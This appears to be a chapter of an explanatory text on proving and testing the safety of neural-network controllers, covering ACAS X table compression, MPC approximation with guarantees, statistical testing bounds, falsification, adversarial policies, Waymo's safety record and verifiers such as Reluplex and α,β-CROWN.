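Checking the whole system directly is impractical. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) put the number of cases for the version with vertical advisories at half a trillion or more. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) instead worked out "safe regions" for that version, the positions and speeds from which an advisory cannot lead to a near collision if the pilot follows it correctly. They proved this with theorem-proving software, then compared the regions with the advisories at the table's grid points.

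Parts of the table passed. In other parts, Jeannin and colleagues found situations where following the table's advisory could lead to a near collision, and they reported these to the developers. Some of these may not be faults. The analysis rejects an advisory that is unsafe if the pilot follows it indefinitely, even if the system would have strengthened or reversed it in time. Some near collisions are also unavoidable, since two aircraft flying head-on may already be too close for any maneuver to work. But the proof assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line, so an advisory that passed could still fail if the intruder turns.

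## Compressing a controller while keeping its guarantee

A proof about a large controller does not automatically apply to a small network that copies it. If someone proves that every advisory in part of a table is safe, and a network changes 2% of those advisories, the proof no longer covers the changed ones. Engineers can compress the table without changing any advisory, store corrections for the states where the network gets the advisory wrong, or design the original controller so that small errors do no harm.

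### Exact compression with decision diagrams

Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables into binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which different paths share any parts they have in common. Their example is a function of three variables that are each true or false:

f = (x and y) or (y and z)

A full decision tree that asks about x, then y, then z has seven questions and eight answers. Much of it is redundant, because f is false whenever y is false, and z doesn't matter if x and y are both true. Removing the redundant questions and merging identical parts leaves four questions. Asking about y first leaves three:

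1. Is y true? If not, f is false.
2. Is x true? If so, f is true.
3. Is z true? If so, f is true, and otherwise it is false.

To turn a table into a diagram, software writes the position of each entry in binary. The tables that Boniol and colleagues used have 10 values of τ, 12 of each speed, 41 of the distance and 39 of each angle, so each position takes 30 bits. They chose a binary code in which neighboring values differ by a single bit. Neighboring states usually have the same advisory, so this code lets the diagram share more of its parts. Software then searched for a good order in which to test the bits, which cut one diagram from about 902,000 questions to 484,000. The best order put the bits for τ near the end, a sign that τ has little influence on the advisory. Boniol and colleagues suggest that dividing the ACAS Xu networks by τ may therefore not have been the best choice.

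The researchers checked every entry in the table and confirmed that the finished program returns the same advisory. If the diagram rounds each measured state to the nearest grid point, as the original system does, it also matches the table between grid points.

ACAS Xu has one table for each of the five previous advisories. The memory needed for each is:

| Version | Memory per table | What it preserves |
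|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | Advisories and scores |
| Networks | 0.5 MB | Both, approximately |
| Networks with a safety net | at least 65 MB | Advisories exactly, scores approximately |
| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | Advisories exactly, no scores |

The diagrams save much of their space by leaving out the scores. A plain list of 90 million advisories at three bits each would take about 34 MB, so the diagram's structure accounts for a 12- to 19-fold reduction. All five diagrams together need about 12 MB, a tenth of what Julian and colleagues thought would fit on older avionics. On four small embedded computers, a diagram returned an advisory in 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 72 to 514 for a network.

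Without the scores, however, a diagram can handle only one intruder and can't support online costs or weighted averages over uncertain states. Boniol and colleagues estimate that including the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. They leave this problem open.

### Faults that an exact copy keeps

Diagrams also make it practical to check the whole table for unwanted advisories. Suppose the system should always advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations. Software builds a diagram of those situations and combines it with the diagram of all states where the system advises something else. If no state is in both, the table meets this requirement at every grid point. Any state in both is a counterexample.

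Boniol and colleagues checked ten properties that other researchers had written to test verification software on the ACAS Xu networks. Six hold in every table they apply to, and four fail in some:

| Property | Previous advisories for which it fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 2 | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 5 | Weak right, strong right |
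| 7 | Weak left, weak right |

The counterexamples are entries in the original tables, so a faithful copy reproduces them. Earlier work had verified several of these properties on some of the networks. Both results can hold because a network can differ from its table, the earlier work covered only a few of the 45 networks, and those networks came from an older table.

A failed property may be harmless. The properties describe what people expected the system to do, and the tables may differ from that for a good reason. Someone who knows the system has to decide whether to change the table or the property.

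### Networks with a safety net

Neural networks copy the lookup tables less faithfully. Boniol and colleagues compared five networks with the tables and found that the networks matched 92 to 99% of the "clear of conflict" advisories but only 57 to 70% of the turn advisories.

The networks probably did not cause all of these disagreements. The 2018 table had about 24 million states for each previous advisory, while the 2026 tables had about 90 million, so the comparison included many states between the networks' original grid points. The designers may also have changed some scores. The single large network from 2018 kept at least 90% of the turns in its own table. Retraining the small networks on the new tables would show how much of the gap comes from compression.

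A safety net corrects such errors with stored parts of the table. Engineers find the regions where the network is unreliable and keep the table's entries for those regions. In flight, the system uses the stored entry if the current state is in one of them, and the network's output otherwise.

This takes far more memory than the network alone. The 65 MB in the table above is 130 times the size of the networks, and that is for a version with one variable fixed, so a complete safety net would probably need more. The disagreements occur mostly among the turns, where the boundaries between advisories are intricate, so the stored regions can't be few and simple.

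The safety net covers only the grid points. To cover the states between them, engineers would also have to round each measurement to the grid before passing it to the network, or prove that the network's advisory stays correct throughout the cell around each point. Even with the safety net, the network's scores remain approximate, so its advisories for several intruders may still differ from the table's.

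### Exception lists for controllers with a proof

Some tables, unlike those of ACAS Xu, come with a full proof of correctness. In abstraction-based design, software divides the plant's states into cells. For each cell and action, it lists every cell the plant could be in one step later, allowing for disturbances. It then works backwards from the goal, marking a cell as "winning" if at least one action leads only to cells already marked as winning. Cells that touch an obstacle are never marked. The resulting table lists, for each winning cell, all the actions that are certain to work.

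A cell often has more than one safe torque. In the scooter's cell from 0.8 to 1.0, a torque of −0.7 leads to a tilt between 0.26 and 0.5, and a torque of −0.2 leads to a tilt between 0.76 and 1.0. Both keep the scooter in the safe set. Zero torque doesn't, because the tilt could reach 1.2.

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, compress these tables as follows:

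1. Train a network to score the actions in each cell, counting every valid action as correct.
2. Run the network on every winning cell.
3. Wherever its top-scoring action is invalid, add the cell and its valid actions to an exception list.
4. In operation, use the list if it contains the current cell, and the network otherwise.

The software has checked every one of the finitely many cells, so the combined controller only takes actions that the original table allows, and the proof still applies. Overfitting does no harm here because the network will never be given a new cell.

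Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on six simulated plants. The network chose an invalid action in 0.002% to 3.6% of cells. The task is easier than copying ACAS Xu, because any valid action is acceptable. For a car with five state variables, the table took up 47 GB and the network 1.5 MB, about 32,000 times less.

These sizes leave out the exception list, which can be much larger than the network. For a car with four state variables, the original table took 2.2 GB, the network took 1.35 MB, and 3.6% of cells were exceptions. If those cells take up 3.6% of the original memory, the list adds about 81 MB, and total memory shrinks by a factor of about 27 instead of 1,700. Storing only one valid action for each exception would make the list smaller without weakening the proof.

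The proof also depends on the lists of possible next cells being complete. In these experiments, Majumdar and colleagues built the lists from sampled trajectories, so the lists are correct only with a certain statistical confidence. The compressed controller keeps the original guarantee, including this uncertainty.

### Model predictive control as a table of regions

The methods so far rely on a finite list of actions. When a valve or motor accepts any value in a range, engineers can't expect the compressed controller to match the original exactly, so they need to know how much error the plant can tolerate.

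The original is often a model predictive controller, or MPC. At every time step, it

1. measures the state,
2. finds the sequence of future actions that has the lowest cost while keeping the predicted states and actions within their limits, and
3. applies the first action, then starts again at the next step.

With a suitable design, model predictive control (MPC) provably keeps the plant stable and within its limits. If the plant and limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, software can solve the problem in advance for every state, which avoids the slow calculation during operation. This is called explicit MPC. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) explains that the solution divides the states into regions with flat sides, each with its own linear formula for the action.

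Suppose the scooter's motor can produce a torque of at most 0.35, and an MPC that looks one step ahead minimises (x⁺)² + (5/7)u². Its explicit form has three regions:

| Tilt x | Torque u |
|---|---|
| Below −0.5 | 0.35 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.7x |
| Above 0.5 | −0.35 |

The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables and limits. While running, the controller also has to find the region that contains the current state. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, note that search trees and similar methods speed this up, but that the table may still be too large for an embedded computer.

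A ReLU network is a natural replacement, because it also divides its inputs into flat-sided regions with a linear formula in each. Two units are enough to reproduce the scooter's table exactly:

u = 0.35 − ReLU(0.7x + 0.35) + ReLU(0.7x − 0.35)

Training, however, generally finds only an approximation of such a formula.

### Designing the original to tolerate errors

Nonlinear plants generally don't have an exact table of this kind. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, instead designed an MPC that can tolerate a copy's errors:

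1. Choose the largest error η that the copy may make in any action.
2. Make the MPC plan within tighter limits than the real ones, so that errors up to η can't push the plant past the real limits. The margin grows with each step ahead, because the effects of errors build up.
3. Calculate the MPC's action in a large number of states and train a network on the results.
4. Check that the network's error stays within η.

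If it does so in every state that the plant visits, the plant stays within its limits and settles close to the target. The scooter's allowance of 0.5 for errors worked the same way. Such an allowance makes the controller more cautious, since it can't use the full range of states and actions.

Hertneck and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, temperature and concentration. The controller holds the reactor at an unstable operating point by adjusting the flow of coolant, which can range from 0 to 2. They set η to 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of that range. An older way of tightening the limits would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, far too small to reach in practice by training. The controller had to produce a new action every 0.1 seconds. The MPC took 0.71 seconds on average to calculate one, while the network took 3 milliseconds.

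### What the statistical check proves

To check the network, Hertneck and colleagues drew starting states at random and simulated the reactor from each one with the network in control. A trajectory passed if the network's error stayed within η until the reactor was close enough to the target for a simple controller to take over safely. Of 34,980 trajectories, 99.87% passed.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this share is likely to be from the true one. For p independent trajectories,

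P(|observed share − true share| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2pε²)

With p = 34,980, the right-hand side is 0.01 when ε is about 0.0087. So with 99% confidence, the true share is at least 0.9987 − 0.0087 = 0.99.

The guarantee is therefore that the reactor is stable and stays within its limits from at least 99% of starting states. The 99% confidence means that random sampling has at most a 1% chance of producing a false guarantee.

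This falls short of a safety certificate. About 45 of the simulated trajectories exceeded the tolerance, so this network breaks the condition the proof relies on. The reactor may still have stayed within its limits in those cases, but the proof doesn't cover them. The scooter network with the faulty strip would probably pass the same check, because random starts rarely land in the strip.

The result also applies only to the simulated reactor and to starting states drawn uniformly. If the real reactor often starts in states where the network does badly, its failure rate could be much higher than 1%. The stated confidence is also slightly too high, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the number of trajectories is fixed in advance. The procedure allows engineers to keep adding trajectories until the network passes, which gives a poor network several chances to pass.

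### Replacing the sample with a bound

For linear plants, software can calculate the largest error exactly instead of sampling it. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) treats this as an optimisation problem of finding the state x that maximises the difference between the MPC's action and the network's. Yes-or-no variables describe whether each ReLU unit is on and which of the MPC's limits are active. Everything else is linear, and standard solvers can search all the combinations by ruling out large groups at once. If the maximum is below the MPC's tolerance, the guarantee holds for every state, with no confidence level needed. Schwan and colleagues provide software that sets up such problems automatically.

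A small worst-case error may still leave the plant slightly off target, like the scooter that settled at a tilt of 0.2. Fabiani and Goulart prove that the plant converges exactly to the target if the error also changes slowly enough with the state near the target. Their software calculates this rate of change exactly too. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails them may still work well.

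For nonlinear plants, *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees* (Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues, 2023) replaced the network with kernel interpolation, which calculates an action from stored solutions at nearby states. A formula gives the method's largest possible error, and the software adds samples until that value is below η. On the same reactor with the same η, the method took 10.3 hours, compared with about 500 hours for Hertneck and colleagues' whole procedure, though on different hardware. At 90,000 test states, the largest error was about half of η.

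The formula requires a measure of how complex the MPC's behavior is, which nobody can determine from a finite number of samples. Tokmak and colleagues estimate it by extrapolation and acknowledge that the estimate may be wrong, in which case the guarantee fails. The number of samples required can also grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Their largest example, a medical plasma device, had three state variables and took 69 hours.

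*Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for an error bound by checking the network's output during operation. The network outputs a whole sequence of actions. At every step, the controller simulates the plant under this sequence and checks that the plant stays within its limits and ends in a region where a simple controller is known to be safe. The fallback is the rest of the previous safe plan, followed by one action from the simple controller. If the new sequence fails the check or does worse on the control objective than the fallback, the controller uses the fallback. The controller therefore always has a safe plan, provided it starts with one.

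They tested this on a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables flying near a wall. The network alone stayed within the limits in 84.8% of runs. Adding the check raised this to 100%, with the fallback used 8% of the time. The reactor used the fallback nearly half the time, almost always because it scored better on the MPC objective. For the quadcopter, the network and the check together ran in about 0.2 milliseconds per step, thousands of times faster than solving the full MPC problem.

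The check is only as accurate as the plant model it simulates. If a gust or a heavier load makes the real quadcopter move differently from the model, it may still hit the wall while following a plan that passed the check. Hose and colleagues leave such mismatches to future work.

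## What testing a trained controller can show

Many controllers are too large, or their surroundings too complicated, for the proofs described so far. Engineers can still test them by running them many times, in a simulator or on the real machine, and counting the failures. This requires neither the network's weights nor the plant's equations.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The value of p that leaves a 5% chance of such a clean run satisfies

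(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a controller has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. The confidence level describes the test: a controller with a failure rate of 3/n would fail at least once in about 95% of such tests. It would still pass about one test in 20, and a controller with a higher failure rate would pass less often.

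If a controller completes 1.5 million simulated encounters without a near mid-air collision, the upper bound on its near-collision rate is 2 per million encounters. The first ACAS Xu network had roughly 190 near collisions in that many encounters, so engineers can estimate its rate directly. To show that a controller fails less than once in a billion flight hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. Jets worldwide fly a little over 75 million hours a year (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*), so the whole fleet would need about 40 years to fly 3 billion hours.

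*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies the same calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the bound after one failure is about 4.7/n.

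Real cars do crash, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a failure rate or to compare it with that of human drivers:

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
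| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance of missing the improvement. Safer controllers take more miles to test because they fail less often.

### When the bound applies

The bound applies to real use only if the trials are drawn from the conditions of use. The scooter network with the faulty strip goes wrong in a thousandth of the safe set. If engineers start it at 3,000 random tilts spread evenly over that set, they have a 95% chance of hitting the strip. If they only start it within 0.2 of upright on windless days, they will never hit the strip, however many trials they run.

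For ACAS X, engineers draw encounters from a statistical model fitted to nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. One part of the model generates the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and another generates their movements from one moment to the next. There may be too little data for new kinds of aircraft, and Katz and colleagues say engineers then have to rely on expert judgment.

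A model of past traffic also describes people who have never met the new controller. If drivers learn that a robotic car always gives way, they may cut in front of it more often, and a situation that was rare in the tests becomes common. Testing a controller with copies of itself has a similar weakness. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a network that scored 240 in a simulated game when it played with copies of itself. With a partner trained to expose its weaknesses without simply sabotaging the game, it scored 4.6. The network had learned a way of playing that relied on players always moving around each other clockwise.

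The simulator also has to be faithful. Suppose that one real encounter in 10,000 involves something the simulator leaves out, such as a pilot who ignores the advisory. The tests provide no information about those encounters, and the controller might fail in all of them. Even if the simulator is perfect otherwise, the bound becomes

3/n + 1/10,000

With 1.5 million clean runs, this is 102 in a million instead of 2, and further runs cannot bring it below 100 in a million.

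Real flights help to check the simulator, but there are never many. While developing ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant to replace TCAS on airliners, the team flew 279 scripted encounters. Even if every one had gone perfectly, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about 1.1%. Katz and colleagues explain that such flights are meant to improve the system and validate the simulation tools, not to demonstrate the required level of safety.

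Finally, test results apply only as long as the network stays the same. Retraining changes its weights, and the new network may fail in states that the old one handled well, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free trials goes back to zero. Developers of ACAS X spent 15 months alternately testing and adjusting its lookup table, and rerunning the simulations after every change was expensive. If other road users or pilots adapt to each new version, a fixed set of test scenarios gradually stops matching the conditions of use.

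### Searching for failures

Random testing spends most of its runs on situations that the controller handles easily. One remedy is importance sampling, in which the simulator generates dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and gives each one less weight. If it makes a maneuver 1,000 times as common, a failure during that maneuver counts as a thousandth of a failure. The weighted count still estimates the real failure rate, but it is hard to know in advance which encounters to favor.

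Falsification looks for a single failure instead of estimating the failure rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines it as finding a sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate its specification. A common method uses optimisation. Software measures how close each run came to failure, then changes the disturbances to bring the next run closer.

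For the scooter, the disturbances are gusts and the margin is the distance between the largest tilt and 1. Suppose the scooter is controlled by the network with the faulty strip between 0.900 and 0.902, and starts at a tilt of 0.8 with gusts of up to 0.46 in either direction. If the gusts are random, only about one run in six million reaches the strip on the third step. A search that makes the tilt as large as possible reaches 0.905 on the third step, just past the strip, and with the strongest gusts the tilt then levels off at 0.92 without a fall. A search that also tries slightly weaker gusts would reach 0.901 and find the failure. The outcome therefore depends on how the search measures progress as well as on the controller.

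Many failures that a search finds are too unlikely to matter. An oncoming car can always swerve into another's lane at the last moment, for example. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore looked for the most likely failure. Their method uses reinforcement learning, but the learner controls the disturbances instead of the machine. With p(w) for the probability of disturbance w, the learner

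maximises p(w₀) · p(w₁) · p(w₂) · …, subject to the run ending in a failure

Its reward has three parts:

- log p(w) at every step, so that unlikely disturbances cost more
- a bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it does not

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most likely failure earns the highest total reward. The miss distance guides the learner before it has found any failure.

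Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS Xa, which they had only as a compiled program with hidden internal variables. Their search controlled the simulator's random numbers, which determined how the pilots flew when no advisory was active. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In some of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the aircraft told to climb was by then below the other. Random simulation given the same computing time found no near mid-air collisions.

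The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, and the search then selected the pilots' movements, so the 18% is not a failure rate. They judged several of the failures to be very rare in practice. In a more important failure, from a set of three-aircraft encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages about who should climb, and the system told them all to keep the same vertical rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

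The same method can compare two versions of a controller, which is useful after retraining. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 flight paths with a near collision only under ACAS X and 39 with one only under TCAS. In large random simulations, ACAS X had 17 to 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS.

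### What a search proves

One failure disproves the claim that a controller is safe under all the tested conditions. Engineers can also replay the failure in the simulator to study its cause. But it only proves that the controller fails in the simulator. Lee and colleagues simulated perfect sensors and left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic, so some of their near collisions might not happen in real flight. Finding one failure also doesn't show how many others there are. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to settle on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, without exploring the rest.

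A search that finds no failure proves much less. In the 82 encounters where Lee and colleagues found no near collision, they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the search didn't draw its runs at random from the conditions of use. Ruling out failures requires a method that covers every case, such as the verification software described in the next section.

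### Opponents trained to win

When the disturbance is another agent, the search can train a whole network to cause failures. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Policies* with simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against each other for at least 680 million time steps. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The researchers froze the runner's network and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay in positions that made the runner fall over or move badly.

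One blocker in Gleave and colleagues' experiments won 86% of its games against the runner. When they hid this blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against it but did worse against normal opponents. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone was not enough to defeat the runner. An engineer who tested the runner only against random or motionless blockers would have estimated a failure rate below 1%, and no number of such tests would have uncovered the blocker that won 86%.

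Additional training protected the runner against the known opponent, but the researchers could then train a new opponent that beat it. The problem persisted in later work on Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The attacking network could win even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move, and one of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

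Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses for the Go program KataGo. After KataGo practiced on positions from the attack, the original attacker never won, but further training brought the attacker's win rate back up to 92%, so the earlier rate of zero would have been very misleading as evidence of safety. Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender produced a network that still lost 81% of its games to a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing effort. Changing the network architecture didn't remove the weakness either.

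These attackers could practice as often as they liked against a frozen copy. Gleave and colleagues point out that engineers normally freeze a safety-critical controller after validating it. Freezing keeps the test results valid but gives an attacker a fixed target. Most drivers aren't trying to cause crashes, so an 86% loss rate doesn't predict how often a controller will fail on the road. Hostile opponents are still useful for finding faults. *Dynasto* (2026) trains a simulated car to make a driving controller fail, counting only crashes that meet preset validity conditions, then replays the car's maneuvers from other starting positions to find more failures.

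### Waymo's record

The strongest statistical evidence for a self-driving system comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Compared with similar human driving, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths.

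Kalra and Paddock estimated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in reported injuries, so 270 million miles are ample for detecting an 82% difference. The record is much less informative about deaths. At the 2013 human rate, about three deaths would be expected over 270 million miles, and even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that the cars' death rate is no higher. Most of this evidence came from carrying passengers, so it was not available before the cars went into service.

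An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the overall result. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026)). But the reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). A combined figure for the three cities would therefore be a poor prediction of the reduction in a fourth city.

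On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Six days later the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

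The low injury rate is compatible with the suspension because driving into a closure without hitting anyone doesn't count as an injury crash, and the average covers many miles without roadworks. Waymo had already tried to fix this problem after similar incidents in May. It paused freeway rides, made changes and gradually resumed service from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. The miles driven through June could not have tested those changes.

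Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told *Fortune* that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles. If one version drives 10 million miles without a death, the rule of three only puts its death rate below 30 per 100 million miles, and that limit is more than 27 times the human rate. Pooling miles from several versions gives a tighter bound on their average death rate, but that average may not describe the version now on the road.

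Reimer also stressed the role of remote staff, who can help when a car runs into difficulty. Waymo's record therefore reflects the combination of cars, software, support staff and choice of roads. It doesn't measure how often other parts of the system corrected a network's mistake, and the same network could have a very different crash rate in a car without those safeguards.

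## Verifying a controller after training

Verification software uses a network's weights to prove a statement about every input in a region, including untested inputs. The easiest statements to prove are open-loop properties, which concern only the network's outputs.

### Splitting a network into linear pieces

A ReLU unit is either on, when it passes its input through unchanged, or off, when it outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the rest of the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so its output is a linear formula. Take the two-unit network that reproduces the scooter's explicit MPC:

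u = 0.35 − ReLU(0.7x + 0.35) + ReLU(0.7x − 0.35)

Below a tilt of −0.5, both units are off and u = 0.35. Between −0.5 and 0.5, only the first unit is on and u = −0.7x. Above 0.5, both are on and u = −0.35. The remaining pattern, with only the second unit on, can't occur. Three short calculations therefore prove that the torque never exceeds 0.35.

Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has 300 units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so any method is likely to be very slow on some networks. Their program, also called Reluplex, avoids checking most of the patterns in practice.

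Reluplex searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output breaks the property. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. Suppose it has to find a tilt at which the scooter's torque is at least 0.3:

1. Start with a tilt of 0 and both units' outputs at 0. The torque is then 0.35, as required, but the first unit's input is 0.35, so its output should be 0.35 as well.
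2. Repair the first unit by lowering its input to 0, which moves the tilt to −0.5.
3. The second unit's input is now −0.7, which agrees with its output of 0. Everything is consistent, so a tilt of −0.5 is an answer.

Reluplex carries out the repairs with an extension of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. If a unit has needed five repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. In each case it recalculates the ranges of the other variables, which can show that more units are always on or always off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled the rest. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds throughout the region, including between the grid points of the original table.

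Reluplex answered each of eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks in at most 93 seconds. The best of five general-purpose solvers answered three of the eight within a four-hour limit.

### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network.

| | Situation | Required output | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
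| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score of "clear of conflict" within a fixed limit | Holds in 41 networks, undecided in 4 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | Holds in 1, fails in 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Holds in 42 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | Holds in 42 |
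| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Holds |
| 6 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Holds |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Undecided |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | Fails |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Holds |
| 10 | Intruder far away, different network from property 6 | "Clear of conflict" | Holds |

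Written out, property 3 states that if

- the distance ρ is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- the direction θ is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees either side of straight ahead,
- the intruder's relative heading ψ is at least 3.10 radians, so that it flies almost directly towards the own aircraft, and
- the own aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more,

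then "clear of conflict" does not have the best score.

Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the table, which had also appeared in simulations. Some of the ten properties fail in the exact tables too, so a failure does not necessarily come from compression.

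### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Reluplex took about 110 hours in total on property 1. Most of the fastest verifiers now start with bounds on the output that are quick to compute, and split into cases only where those bounds are too loose.

The simplest version passes ranges through the network. With the scooter's tilt between −1 and 1, the first unit outputs between 0 and 1.05 and the second between 0 and 0.35. This gives an upper bound on the torque of 0.35 − 0 + 0.35 = 0.70, which is twice the true maximum because the calculation combines the first unit's lowest output with the second unit's highest, and no single tilt produces both.

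Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. If a unit's input z lies between l < 0 and h > 0, its output lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l) / (h − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line for the second unit is 0.175x + 0.175. With α = 0.25, the lower line for the first unit is 0.175x + 0.0875. Substituting both into the formula for the torque gives

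u ≤ 0.35 − (0.175x + 0.0875) + (0.175x + 0.175) = 0.4375

The terms in x cancel, and the bound is much closer to 0.35. With α = 0 or α = 1 the bound would again be 0.70, so the software adjusts these slopes to get the tightest bound it can.

To prove that the torque never exceeds 0.4, the software has to branch into two cases, with the first unit off or on. If it is off, the tilt is at most −0.5, the second unit is off too, and the torque is exactly 0.35. If it is on, the tilt is at least −0.5, and a new upper line for the second unit again gives a maximum of 0.35. Both values are below 0.4, so this one split proves the property. In a larger network, the software discards each branch whose bound proves the property and keeps splitting the others, which is why the method is called branch and bound.

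### VNN-COMP 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on the same networks and properties, with a time limit for each query. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, using linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

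A verifier settles a query by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample. For each benchmark, the table shows the best result by any verifier that gave no incorrect answers on it.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov functions for a quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
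| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing with a simulated camera | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
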